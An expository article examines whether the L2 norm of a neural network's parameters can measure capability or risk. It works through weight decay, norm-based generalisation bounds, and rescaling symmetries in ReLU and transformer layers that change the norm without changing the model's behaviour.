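# The L2 norm of network parameters as a proxy for model capability and risk

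## What the L2 norm of a network's parameters is, and what a proxy must do

The L2 norm of a neural network measures the overall size of its parameters. It is the square root of the sum of their squares. Anyone who has the weights can compute it in one pass over them, without running the model. Learning theorists have used norms of this kind since the 1990s to work out when a network will perform well on data outside its training set. Because the norm is easy to compute and has this theory behind it, it is an appealing candidate for a proxy, a stand-in for something harder to measure, in this case how capable or dangerous a finished model is.

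### Networks, training and the generalisation gap

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or an encoded sentence, into another, such as scores for possible labels or next words. It does this in layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers called weights and then applies a simple fixed function to every entry of the result. One common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. Many layers also add a few constants called biases. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and large language models have billions of them.

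Training usually starts from random weights. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a fixed set of examples. The training program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this loss.

A developer wants a network that makes few errors on new data but can only minimise its errors on the training sample. In the standard framing, which *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) sets out, both sets of examples come from the same unknown distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rates on new and training data. A network that gets 2% of its training images wrong and 10% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points. When a network has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights reach zero training error, and a good number of them do badly on new data.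 Telling them apart requires a measure other than training error, and the size of the weights is one of the oldest candidates.

### Four measures of size, on one small matrix

Take a layer whose weight matrix W has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the L2 norm of all its entries. Here the squared entries are 9, 0, 16 and 25, which sum to 50, so the norm is √50, or about 7.07.

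The root mean square (RMS) weight is the norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, and it measures the typical size of a single entry. For four entries with a norm of 7.07, it is 7.07 / 2, or about 3.54.

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input vector. The input (1, 1) has length √2, and W turns it into (3, 9), which has length √90, so W stretches it by a factor of about 6.71. This is the most W stretches any input, so it is the spectral norm of W. The input (1, −1) is stretched by a factor of only about 2.24. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two factors, √(6.71² + 2.24²) ≈ √50, so it can never be smaller than the spectral norm.

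The parameter norm is the L2 norm of every weight in the network taken as one long vector. People usually mean this norm when they say "the L2 norm of the model". Suppose W feeds a second layer with two weights, 5 and 5, and no biases. The squares add across layers, 50 + 50 = 100, so the parameter norm is 10 and the RMS weight over all six weights is about 4.08.

### Why anyone thought small weights were good

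The idea is older than modern neural networks. In *Ridge Regression*, Hoerl and Kennard (1970) studied linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of input features. When some features nearly duplicate others, ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the data, tends to return a weight vector whose L2 norm is far too large.

*Weight Decay*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with two thermometers side by side. A model with weights (1, 1) and a model with weights (501, −499) make the same prediction whenever the thermometers agree, because both pairs of weights sum to 2. But if the readings differ by a tenth of a degree, half of it on each side of the true value, the second model's prediction jumps by 50 degrees. On a small sample, these jumps can happen to match the noise in the data, and least squares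 will then return the second model. The squared norms are 2 and 500,002, so even a very light penalty on the squared norm rules out the second model.

Ridge regression adds such a penalty. It returns the shortest of all weight vectors with the same error on the data. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some amount of shortening always brings the estimate closer to the true weights on average, though the right amount depends on the noise and the true weights, which nobody knows beforehand.

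The neural-network version is weight decay. Add (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty, and each step of plain gradient descent becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × (gradient of the loss),

where η is the learning rate, the size of the nudge. With η = 0.05 and λ = 1/3, every step first multiplies all the weights by about 0.983 and then applies the usual correction from the data. (For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the penalty and the shrinking are no longer the same thing.)

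Penalising the squared norm also has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we believe each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The prior probability of a weight vector w is then proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²), and finding the most probable weights given the data is equivalent to minimising the data error plus a multiple of the squared norm. With n examples and noise of standard deviation σ, the corresponding penalty coefficient is λ = σ²/(nτ²), so the prior has less influence as n grows.

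In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay (1991) applied this reading to neural networks. He scored networks by their "evidence", the probability that a model gives to the observed data after averaging over its prior. The scores tracked test error very well, but the match became much poorer when he forced all the weights to decay at the same rate. Using a single parameter norm for a whole network relies on the same assumption, that the weights in every layer share one bell curve.

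Dive into Deep Learning tests weight decay on a model with 200 weights, each with a true value of 0.1, and 300 noisy training examples. Without weight decay, the fitted weights have a norm of about 2.0 and a loss on new data between 1.1 and 1.8, depending on the software framework. With λ = 1/3, the norm falls to about 1.2 and the loss to between 0.75 and 1.04. Most of weight decay's advantage disappears if one stops the unpenalised run when its loss on new data is lowest, after two or three passes through the training data.

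### The simplicity argument, and Bartlett's theorem

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, made an argument for weight decay that people still repeat. When weights outnumber examples, the settings with zero training error form a valley, and the training data don't determine where in it training should stop. A tiny amount of weight decay moves training toward the point with the smallest norm. Krogh and Hertz showed that this point is the best choice on average for a linear network. They conceded that no such proof exists for networks in general, where they called it "the one that Ockham would probably have chosen". They also tested weight decay on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English text. In a network with about 8,400 weights, it clearly lowered the squared error on unseen words, but lowered the rate of wrong phonemes by less.

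The same intuition turns up in online discussion of large language models. One forum commenter described training with an L2 penalty as a search for the simplest solution, where "simple" is "defined as lower parameter norm". This idea has some mechanical basis. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain that large weights tend to produce sharp transitions inside the network, so that small changes in the input cause large changes in the output. Still, defining simplicity as a small norm does not show that the two go together. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, notes that a justification for preferring simplicity has been elusive in both philosophy of science and machine learning. He defends the procedure of trading some fit for simplicity while learning, which does not justify ranking finished models by their norm.

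The theory began separately, with the question of how many training examples a network needs. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) derived a number sufficient for reliable learning, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. In practice, networks often did well with far fewer examples. *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...* (Bartlett, 1996) offered the explanation that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. If a network has small weights and classifies most of its training examples correctly by a clear margin, the paper's bound on its error on new data depends on the size of the weights, the depth of the network and the number of examples. The bound does not get worse however many hidden units the network has.

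People who cite the title tend to leave out two details of the result. Bartlett measures "size" as the sum of the absolute values of the weights going into each unit, which he caps separately for each unit, rather than as the L2 norm of the whole network. Small weights also guarantee nothing unless the error on the training data is small, since a network with all its weights at zero has the smallest possible norm and has learned nothing.

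### Capacity, capability and risk

These results constrain capacity, which is how rich a set of functions a class of networks can fit. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) measure capacity by the number of examples needed before training error becomes a reliable guide to error on new data. This is roughly the largest number of examples the class could fit with randomly assigned labels. Limiting the norm restricts the networks to a smaller class, which can memorise less. They add that complexity is meaningful only within a specific class, such as one architecture at one size. The theory therefore does not support comparing the norms of small and large models, which is the first thing a regulator would want to do.

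Capability, as distinct from capacity, is what a particular trained model can do, as measured by performance tests. Low capacity can give a small generalisation gap, but a small gap doesn't make a model capable. A model that guesses at random among ten labels gets 90% wrong on both training data and new data, so its gap is zero. Fleuret teaches in *L2 and L1 penalties* that the L2 penalty raises the training error while it narrows the gap. Whether the model performs better overall depends on which effect is larger.

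The 200-weight example illustrates the difference. Its expected loss is exactly half the squared distance from the true weights, plus 0.5 for noise. The true weight vector has norm 1.4 and loss 0.5. Flipping the sign of every weight leaves the norm at 1.4 but raises the loss to 4.5, three times that of a model that ignores its inputs.

Risk is even less directly related to the norm than capability is, because it is the likelihood and severity of harm from a model as trained, equipped, safeguarded and deployed. The parameter norm is the same whether a developer puts the weights behind filters and a usage monitor or gives them access to a shell and a credit card. At most, then, the norm could indicate risk indirectly, through capability. The theory doesn't establish that link, so evidence from actual models would have to.

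### Two worked examples

The parameter norm equals the RMS weight times the square root of the number of parameters. At an RMS weight of 0.02, a model with 7 billion parameters has a norm of about 1,670, and a model with 70 billion has a norm of about 5,290. The second norm is √10 times the first only because the model has ten times as many parameters. To match the smaller model's norm, the larger model would need an RMS weight of about 0.0063. Even an untrained 70-billion-parameter network filled with random numbers of RMS size 0.02 has a norm of about 5,290. Across models of different sizes, the raw norm therefore largely reflects the parameter count, which is already available.

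One could divide the count out and compare RMS weights instead. The second example applies to that measure too. Take a trained language model and shuffle the entries at random within each weight matrix. All the same numbers are still there, so every Frobenius norm, the parameter norm and the RMS weight stay exactly as they were. The model's skill is gone, because what it learned lay in which weight connected which input to which output. In the small matrix from earlier, shuffling might give the rows (3, 4) and (5, 0). The Frobenius norm is still 7.07, but the input (1, 1) now produces (7, 5) instead of (3, 9). (The spectral norm does move, from 6.71 to 6.32, since it depends on how the entries are arranged.)

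Developers don't release models with shuffled parameters, so one could fairly argue that a proxy only has to work among models produced by ordinary training. Height, for example, is a usable proxy for age among schoolchildren but not among adults. This argument gives up the idea that the norm measures capability in itself. It claims only that the two correlate under particular training practices, and that claim needs experiments.

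### Three tests for a proxy

The rest of the discussion holds the parameter norm, and the alternatives to it, to three tests.

1. Does the measure stay fixed when behaviour is fixed? Two models that give the same output for every input have the same capability, so a good measure should give them the same value. There is reason to worry even in linear regression. Re-express one feature in millimetres instead of metres and its weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000, its share of the squared norm by a factor of a million, and the predictions do not change at all. Deep networks allow similar rescalings between their own layers.

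2. Does it differ when capability differs? The shuffled model shows that the parameter norm can fail here completely. How often it fails among normally trained models is an empirical matter.

3. Does it hold up when someone has a reason to lower it? A measure can track capability well for as long as nobody cares about its value. Once a rule or a release decision depends on it, developers will look for the cheapest way to bring the number down, and if they can do that while leaving the model's abilities alone, the limit does not restrain those abilities.

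## How weight norms enter bounds on generalisation

A generalisation bound is a theorem stating that, with high probability, a model's error on new data is at most its training error plus a computable extra term. Weight norms appear in this extra term. For linear models, the proof is short and the norm does control overfitting, however many parameters the model has. Similar bounds exist for deep networks, but for networks of ordinary size the extra term is far too large to be useful.

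### Fitting coin flips

Take m training inputs, throw away their labels and toss a fair coin for each one: heads is +1, tails is −1. The new labels contain nothing to learn. If a class of functions can match them anyway, whatever the tosses, then a good fit to the real labels is weak evidence of learning too. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class matches coin flips on average. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, define it for a class H as

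R(H) = E[ sup over h in H of (1/m) Σ εᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, E averages over the tosses, and "sup" picks the function that does best on each set of tosses. When the outputs are ±1, a class that can reproduce every pattern has complexity 1, and a class with only one function has complexity 0.

A standard theorem converts this into a bound on the generalisation gap. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most 2R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/2m), where R is now the complexity of the losses. This is no larger than the complexity of the predictions if the loss changes no faster than the prediction does. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.016, so the bound depends mainly on R.

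Suppose the predictors are linear functions w·x, with weight vectors of norm at most B and inputs of length at most X. For a given set of tosses, Σ εᵢ(w·xᵢ) equals w·v, where v = Σ εᵢxᵢ. This is largest when w has length B and points in the same direction as v, and its value is then B‖v‖. The complexity is therefore B/m times the average length of v.

To find that length, expand the square. ‖v‖² is the sum of the ‖xᵢ‖² plus cross terms of the form εᵢεⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ). The tosses are independent, so every cross term averages to zero, and the average of ‖v‖² is at most mX². An average length never exceeds the square root of the average squared length, so v has an average length of at most X√m. (It is a random walk: m steps of length X in random directions get only about √m steps from home.) Hence

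R ≤ (B/m) × X√m = BX/√m.

The bound does not depend on the number of weights. With B = 10, X = 1 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.1 whether the model has twenty features or twenty million. Halving the bound requires either half the norm or four times as many examples. The earlier thermometer model with huge weights needs about 250,000 times as many examples as the other one for the same guarantee.

### From one layer to many

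In a deep network each layer multiplies the output of the one before, so the sizes of the layers multiply too. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved a bound for ReLU networks by peeling off one layer at a time. Each peel costs a factor equal to the cap on that layer's Frobenius norm, and another factor of 2 for the ReLU. What remains at the bottom is the linear case, so for d layers the complexity is at most of the order of

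2^d × X × ‖W₁‖_F × … × ‖W_d‖_F / √m.

Width does not appear in the bound, which also holds for a network with infinitely many units per layer. Depth enters through both the factor 2^d and the number of norms in the product.

If a network has d layers and parameter norm P, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most (P/√d)^d, with equality when every layer has the same norm. A cap on P therefore gives a guarantee, but a weak one. In a four-layer network, the product is at most 625 when P = 10 but can reach 10,000 when P = 20. The 2015 paper also proves that a bound based only on the overall norm must grow exponentially with depth. The L2 norm is a borderline case, because if the squares in its definition are replaced by any higher power, a wide enough network of three or more layers can fit any number of examples with an arbitrarily small norm.

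Golowich and colleagues remove the factor of 2^d. They rewrite the complexity as the logarithm of an exponential and peel off the layers inside the logarithm. The factors of 2 still multiply to 2^d there, but they contribute only log 2^d, which is proportional to d, and some tuning reduces this to √(2d ln 2) + 1. For 50 layers, this factor is about 9 instead of about 10¹⁵.

The product of the layers' norms remains in the bound, and Golowich and colleagues proved that some dependence on it is generally inevitable. Under further assumptions, they also removed the explicit dependence on depth, but only if the product stays below a constant, a condition they call "quite restrictive in practice". If each layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, for example, the product for a network of depth d is 2^d. Using spectral norms, which are usually much smaller, can make the condition less restrictive. Spectral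 norms alone cannot give a bound independent of network size, but *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives one that uses the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others.

### Why the norm needs a margin

A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so only the order of the scores affects its error rate. Halving every weight in a five-layer ReLU network without biases divides every score by 2⁵ = 32, which changes neither their order nor the labels. Repeated halving can therefore bring the norm arbitrarily close to zero without changing the error rate. A bound on the error rate that used the norm alone would then give a tiny gap between training and test error for any such network, including one that had memorised random labels.

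Norm-based bounds also need the margin, which for one example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. It is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. Halving the weights divides both the margin and the product of the layer norms by 32, so their ratio stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound that uses the margin without norms is invalid, because scaling up the weights would inflate the margin.

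Researchers usually use a low percentile of the margins over the training set, since the smallest margin depends on a single unusual example. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues used the 5th percentile. They also explain why raw norms are hard to compare between training runs. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models, keeps falling as the gap between correct and incorrect scores grows. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, the easiest way to lower the loss further is to scale up its weights, so the norm grows without bound. The final norm then depends mostly on when training stopped.

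Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built the margin into the theorem itself. Their bound on the error rate is the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a term which, for ReLU networks and up to constants and logarithms, is

X × S / (γ√m).

S, the "spectral complexity", is the product of the layers' spectral norms and a correction factor, (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2), where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Wᵢ − Mᵢ. The analyst fixes the reference matrices Mᵢ in advance. If they are zero, the correction factor measures the weights themselves. The identity matrix is a better choice for networks whose layers start out close to copying their input, and the correction factor then measures how far the weights are from the identity.

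Bartlett and colleagues tested their bound on AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms, which limits how strongly a change in the input can change the output, closely followed the gap between test and training error. They mention in passing that the L2 norm of the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing by the margin removed that growth. Adding weight decay made no visible difference to the normalised margins.

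### A bound of 3.5 million on an error rate

Neyshabur and colleagues give the norm-based capacity of a ReLU network, up to a term for the size of the inputs, as

(1/γ²) × ∏ 4‖Wᵢ‖_F²,

with one factor for each layer. Rademacher complexity typically scales as √(capacity/m), which gives a rough size for the bound on the gap.

A modest network might have five layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an RMS weight of 0.03, a margin of 1 and 50,000 training examples.

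- Each layer has a Frobenius norm of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, so its factor is 4 × 900 = 3,600.
- Five such factors multiply to 3,600⁵, or about 6 × 10¹⁷.
- Dividing by 50,000 gives about 1.2 × 10¹³, whose square root is about 3.5 million.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out, and learning theorists call it vacuous. To bring this bound down to 1, the network would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ training examples, or weights about twenty times smaller at the same margin. The network is ordinary, with a parameter norm of only about 67.

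The newer theorems give bounds much smaller than 3.5 million, but still too large to be useful as guarantees. For inputs of length 1, the bound of Golowich and colleagues is about 395,000. If the weights are independent random numbers, each layer has a spectral norm of about 1.9, and the main term of the spectral bound is about 600 before constants and logarithms.

### Bounds that grow as the network improves

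A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly by test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked the simplest case, training the same architecture on more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples, m, grew, test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to m. The parameter norm, which is the distance of the weights from zero, also did not behave as the bounds require.

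The bounds therefore grew as test error fell, at least as fast as m^0.68, where m is the number of training examples. With ten times the data, test error falls by a factor of about 2.7 while the bound rises by a factor of about 4.8. These runs updated the weights after every example, and this problem was less severe with larger batches. Still, the better-trained network has the larger norm in this ordinary setting.

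Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence, the proof technique behind nearly all these results. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every function in a class at once. Capping the norm is one way to shrink the class, but they built an example where no amount of shrinking helps.

Each input in the example has a short part that encodes the label and a very long part that is random noise. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step for each training example. Its weights on the short part then point in the right direction, and its weights on the long part are the sum of the training noise, with each term's sign set by its label. On a new input, the short part adds 4 to the score in the correct direction. The new noise is almost at right angles to the summed training noise and adds almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right.

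If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the signal still contributes 4, but the stored noise contributes about −32, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The flipped dataset is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform bound has to cover both datasets, so it has to allow for a classifier with almost no error on new data and 100% error on a typical sample. This forces the bound up to nearly 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that training actually produces, all with tiny test error.

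The linear bound from earlier fails in the same way. In this example ‖w‖ grows in proportion to √m, so BX/√m does not shrink with more data. The norm is large because the weights store noise that has almost no effect on new inputs.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a wide two-layer ReLU network trained to distinguish points on two nested spheres. They conjecture that training in deep learning generally finds a boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny wrinkles around the training data. Their proofs apply only to two-sided bounds, which cap the generalisation gap in both directions. The proofs also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay, which developers commonly use.

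### Error against norm in linear models

For simple models, researchers can calculate the test error exactly instead of bounding it. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear regression and for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer. As a model gets more parameters, its test error often falls, climbs to a peak near the point where the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied how this curve changes when the norm of the fitted weights replaces the parameter count on the horizontal axis.

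In the random-feature model, double descent disappears when test error is plotted against the norm instead of the number of parameters. The curve is U-shaped while there are fewer parameters than examples. Once there are more, error rises with the norm, almost linearly when regularisation is light. But the curve folds back on itself, so two models can have the same norm and different errors. With the training data held fixed, the one with more parameters has the lower error.

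Their formulas for linear regression illustrate this in an example with 500 independent features of equal variance, a true weight vector with a squared norm of 10, and noise of variance 1. When several weight vectors fit the data perfectly, the method picks the shortest.

| Training examples | Squared norm of fitted weights | Error beyond the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| 400 | 12 | 6 |
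| 750 | 12 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

A model that always predicts zero has an error of 10 on this scale, and the fit with the smallest norm is barely better. The two middle rows have the same norm, but their errors differ by a factor of three.

Scaling laws, which describe how error falls as models and datasets grow, also take a different form when written in terms of the norm. For the random-feature model, Wang and colleagues write the error as C × n^(−a) × N^b, where n is the number of examples and N is the squared norm. The sign of b depends on the regime, so a larger norm can go with either higher or lower error. They state that they are not claiming the norm is the best measure of capacity.

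### Bounds for language models count bits

These results don't carry over directly to language models. The exact formulas cover models that train a single layer of weights, whereas a language model trains all its layers together. The margin bounds assume that each example has one right answer, which the network can learn to score clearly above the rest, but a sentence has many reasonable continuations and no model can score each of them above all the others. The bounds also assume independent examples. Words in a document depend on each other, so the independent unit is the whole document, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

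Finzi and colleagues get a useful bound without using a norm. Few models can be described in a small number of bits, so there are fewer chances for one of them to fit the data by luck. The main quantity in their bound is the compressed size of the model divided by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). They handle the dependence between tokens by asking only how much the loss would change if each next token were drawn afresh, with the text before it unchanged.

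In the paper's worked example, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and stores each parameter in 3 bits. Its compressed size is about 1/9 of a nat per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Multiplying this by 11, the loss from guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, gives about 1.2. Smaller terms bring the bound on the generalisation gap to about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, well below the 11 of random guessing. When evaluated on Pythia, a family of open language models, the bound improved as the models got larger.

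The bound covers only new tokens in contexts from the training data, and it applies to the compressed model rather than the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects to compression bounds in general because a guarantee for the compressed model may not hold for the original.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter description of a trained model. A student model generates candidate training samples from a known random seed, and a stronger teacher model picks which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the seed and the list of picks can rebuild the student exactly, so the list is a complete description of it. Each pick takes few bits to record when student and teacher nearly agree. The length of the list does not depend on the number of parameters, but it comes to about 1 bit per parameter for models with the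 usual balance of size and data. A PAC-Bayes bound loosens as a model departs further from expectations fixed before training, and using this description in such a bound gives the best guarantees so far for models with billions of parameters. At equal loss, larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones, whereas an unadjusted parameter norm would tend to rank them in the opposite order.

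Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, base their bound on the number of distinct features that appear across a dataset instead of on norms. They find these features by training a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a few active features at a time. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound beats random guessing with about 50,000 samples. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the finished model's loss on fresh data gives a tighter bound. That inequality limits how far an average over independent samples can differ from the true average. For an error rate measured on 50,000 fresh examples, it puts the true rate at most about 0.55 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. The norm-based calculation above also used 50,000 examples and gave 3.5 million, so a norm bound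 has little practical use for someone who can run the model on new data.

### Which way the inference runs

All the norm bounds here are upper bounds on the gap. If a network's norm is small relative to its margin and it had enough training examples, its gap must be small. A large norm only raises the bound, and the true gap can be anywhere below it, as it was in Nagarajan and Kolter's digit classifiers. Golowich and colleagues also proved lower bounds, but these apply to whole classes of networks. They show that some networks with norms that large can fit random labels, but not whether a particular trained network has done anything similar.

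Norm bounds are even less informative about capability, because they limit the generalisation gap but not the training error. For language models that see most of their data about once, Finzi and colleagues describe this gap as extremely small compared with the rest of the loss. Strong and weak models then differ mostly in how well they fit their training text, which even a perfect bound on the gap would not determine. So no bound implies that a large norm means high capability or a small norm low capability. The regression with 50 examples had a small norm because it had learned almost nothing, but halving all the weights of a bias-free ReLU classifier also halves its norm and leaves its answers exactly the same.

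## Rescalings that change the norm but not the network's behaviour

The network f(x) = a·ReLU(bx) has one hidden unit and two weights. With a = 1 and b = 1, it returns x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. With a = 0.1 and b = 10, it computes the same function, because ReLU(10x) = 10·ReLU(x) and multiplying by 0.1 cancels the factor of 10. The squared parameter norm, however, rises from 2 to 100.01. With a = 0.001 and b = 1,000, the squared norm is about a million, and the outputs are still the same.

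The cancellation works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. In a larger ReLU network, multiplying any hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the rest of the network with the same inputs as before. A network with a thousand hidden units therefore has a thousand independent rescalings that change the norm but not the output. Because of this scale symmetry, the parameter norm fails the first test for a proxy, that the measure stay fixed when behaviour does. Many current language models don't use plain ReLU layers, so the objection applies to them only if their components can be rescaled in a similar way.

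### The same freedom in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each block takes a normalised copy of this vector as input and adds its output back to the original. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately.

Many recent models use a gated feed-forward layer, SwiGLU, which computes

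W_down [ Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ].

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU, z/(1 + e^(−z)). The up projection W_up enters linearly, so multiplying any of its rows by s and dividing the matching column of the down projection W_down by s leaves the layer's output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule, in which each hidden channel has its own s. The gate matrix can't be rescaled this way, because Swish(2) is 1.76 while twice Swish(1) is 1.46. The gated layer still has as many free scaling factors as a ReLU layer of the same width, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out.

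With 4,096 inputs, 14,336 hidden channels and an RMS weight of 0.02, W_up and W_down each have a Frobenius norm of about 153, and their joint norm is about 217. Multiplying W_up by 10 and dividing W_down by 10 raises the joint norm to about 1,533.

In attention, each head computes a value vector for every token with a matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. These steps are linear in the values, so multiplying W_V by c and W_O by 1/c leaves the output unchanged. The weights in the average depend on a score for each pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The matrices W_Q and W_K produce the queries and keys, so doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes no score. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists these pairs of matrices and checks that the rescalings still work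 in current designs. Where several query heads share one set of keys and values, each rescaling has one factor per group instead of one per head.

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) limit how the query and key weights can change without affecting attention scores. They rotate each query and key, two coordinates at a time, by angles that depend on the token's position. Without RoPE, one could multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and undo it in the key weights. With RoPE, according to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), one can only scale and rotate each two-coordinate plane separately. For a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves 64 scales and 64 angles, compared with 16,384 entries in an unrestricted matrix. Only the scales can change the L2 norm.

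Query-key normalisation, by contrast, adds a way to rescale the weights without changing the network's behaviour. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small language models, uses it because queries and keys can otherwise keep growing during training. The model divides each query and key by its own root mean square before comparing them. This division cancels any positive factor applied to W_Q, so W_K needs no compensating change. The formula in *DNT* (2025) shows that only the direction of each query remains, multiplied by a few learned constants called gains.

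The other normalisation steps also have gains, one for each coordinate of the vector they normalise. When a weight matrix follows a gain, one can multiply the corresponding column of the matrix by the gain and then set the gain to 1 without changing the output. Suppose the gain is 0.2, it feeds a single matrix, and the column has length 5. Together they contribute 0.04 + 25 = 25.04 to the squared norm. After folding, the gain and the column length are both 1, so the contribution is 2. *SliceGPT* (2024) and *QuaRot* (2024), two compression methods, fold gains this way before rotating the entire residual stream. The rotation changes neither the output nor the norm of any matrix. The symmetries that make the norm a worse measure are those that, unlike rotation, stretch the parameters.

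### Layers with no fixed size

The query matrix under query-key normalisation is a scale-invariant layer. If a normalisation step N divides a vector by its length, then N(cWx) = N(Wx) for every positive c. No other matrix has to compensate, so W can have any positive norm. Linear layers followed by batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, have the same property. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) showed that an L2 penalty on such layers has no regularising effect and only influences how fast they learn.

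Transformers that normalise before each block have a collective version of this. The matrices that write to the residual stream are the token embeddings and every W_O and W_down. Divide all of them by 10,000 and the stream shrinks by 10,000 everywhere. Every matrix that reads the stream does so after a normalisation step, which restores the original size. If the output layer has its own weights and a normalisation step before it, the predictions don't change. One can then use the value–output and up–down trades to spread the reduction, so that W_V, W_O, W_up and W_down are each 100 times smaller than they were. (Normalisation steps add a small constant, ε, to avoid dividing by zero, and it has to shrink by the square of the same factor. It is a setting rather than a weight, so it doesn't count toward the norm.)

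Scaling the output layer is a weaker example, because it does change the outputs. A language model turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying the output weights by 3 changes the scores to 6, 3 and 0, and the probabilities to 95%, 5% and 0.2%. The model is more confident, but its top answer is the same, as it was for the classifier with halved weights. Anyone who runs the model can also reverse the change by adjusting the temperature, a number that sampling software divides the scores by. With the output weights tripled, a temperature of 3 restores the original probabilities.

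### Rescaling for quantisation

Engineers already rescale models like this for practical reasons such as quantisation, which saves memory and time by storing each number in a few bits, often as an 8-bit integer. An 8-bit integer has 256 levels, and the largest number in a matrix sets the spacing between them. In large language models, a few channels of the activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers) are about 100 times larger than the others, which leaves an ordinary channel with two or three usable levels. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that rounding activations to 8 bits with the usual hardware-friendly methods cut the average accuracy of OPT-175B, an open language model, from 71.6% to about 32% on four benchmarks.

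Their remedy is to divide each activation channel by a factor and multiply the matching row of the next weight matrix by the same factor:

XW = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) W).

The division adds no computation at run time, because it can usually be built into the parameters of the previous layer. For most models, the factor for a channel is the square root of the ratio of its largest activation to its largest weight. If a channel's activations peak at 100 and its weights at 1, the factor is 10 and both now peak at 10. That row's contribution to the squared norm has grown a hundredfold. The rescaling doesn't change the network's outputs, although the rounding to 8 bits that follows changes them slightly. With the rescaling, OPT-175B keeps its accuracy in 8 bits.

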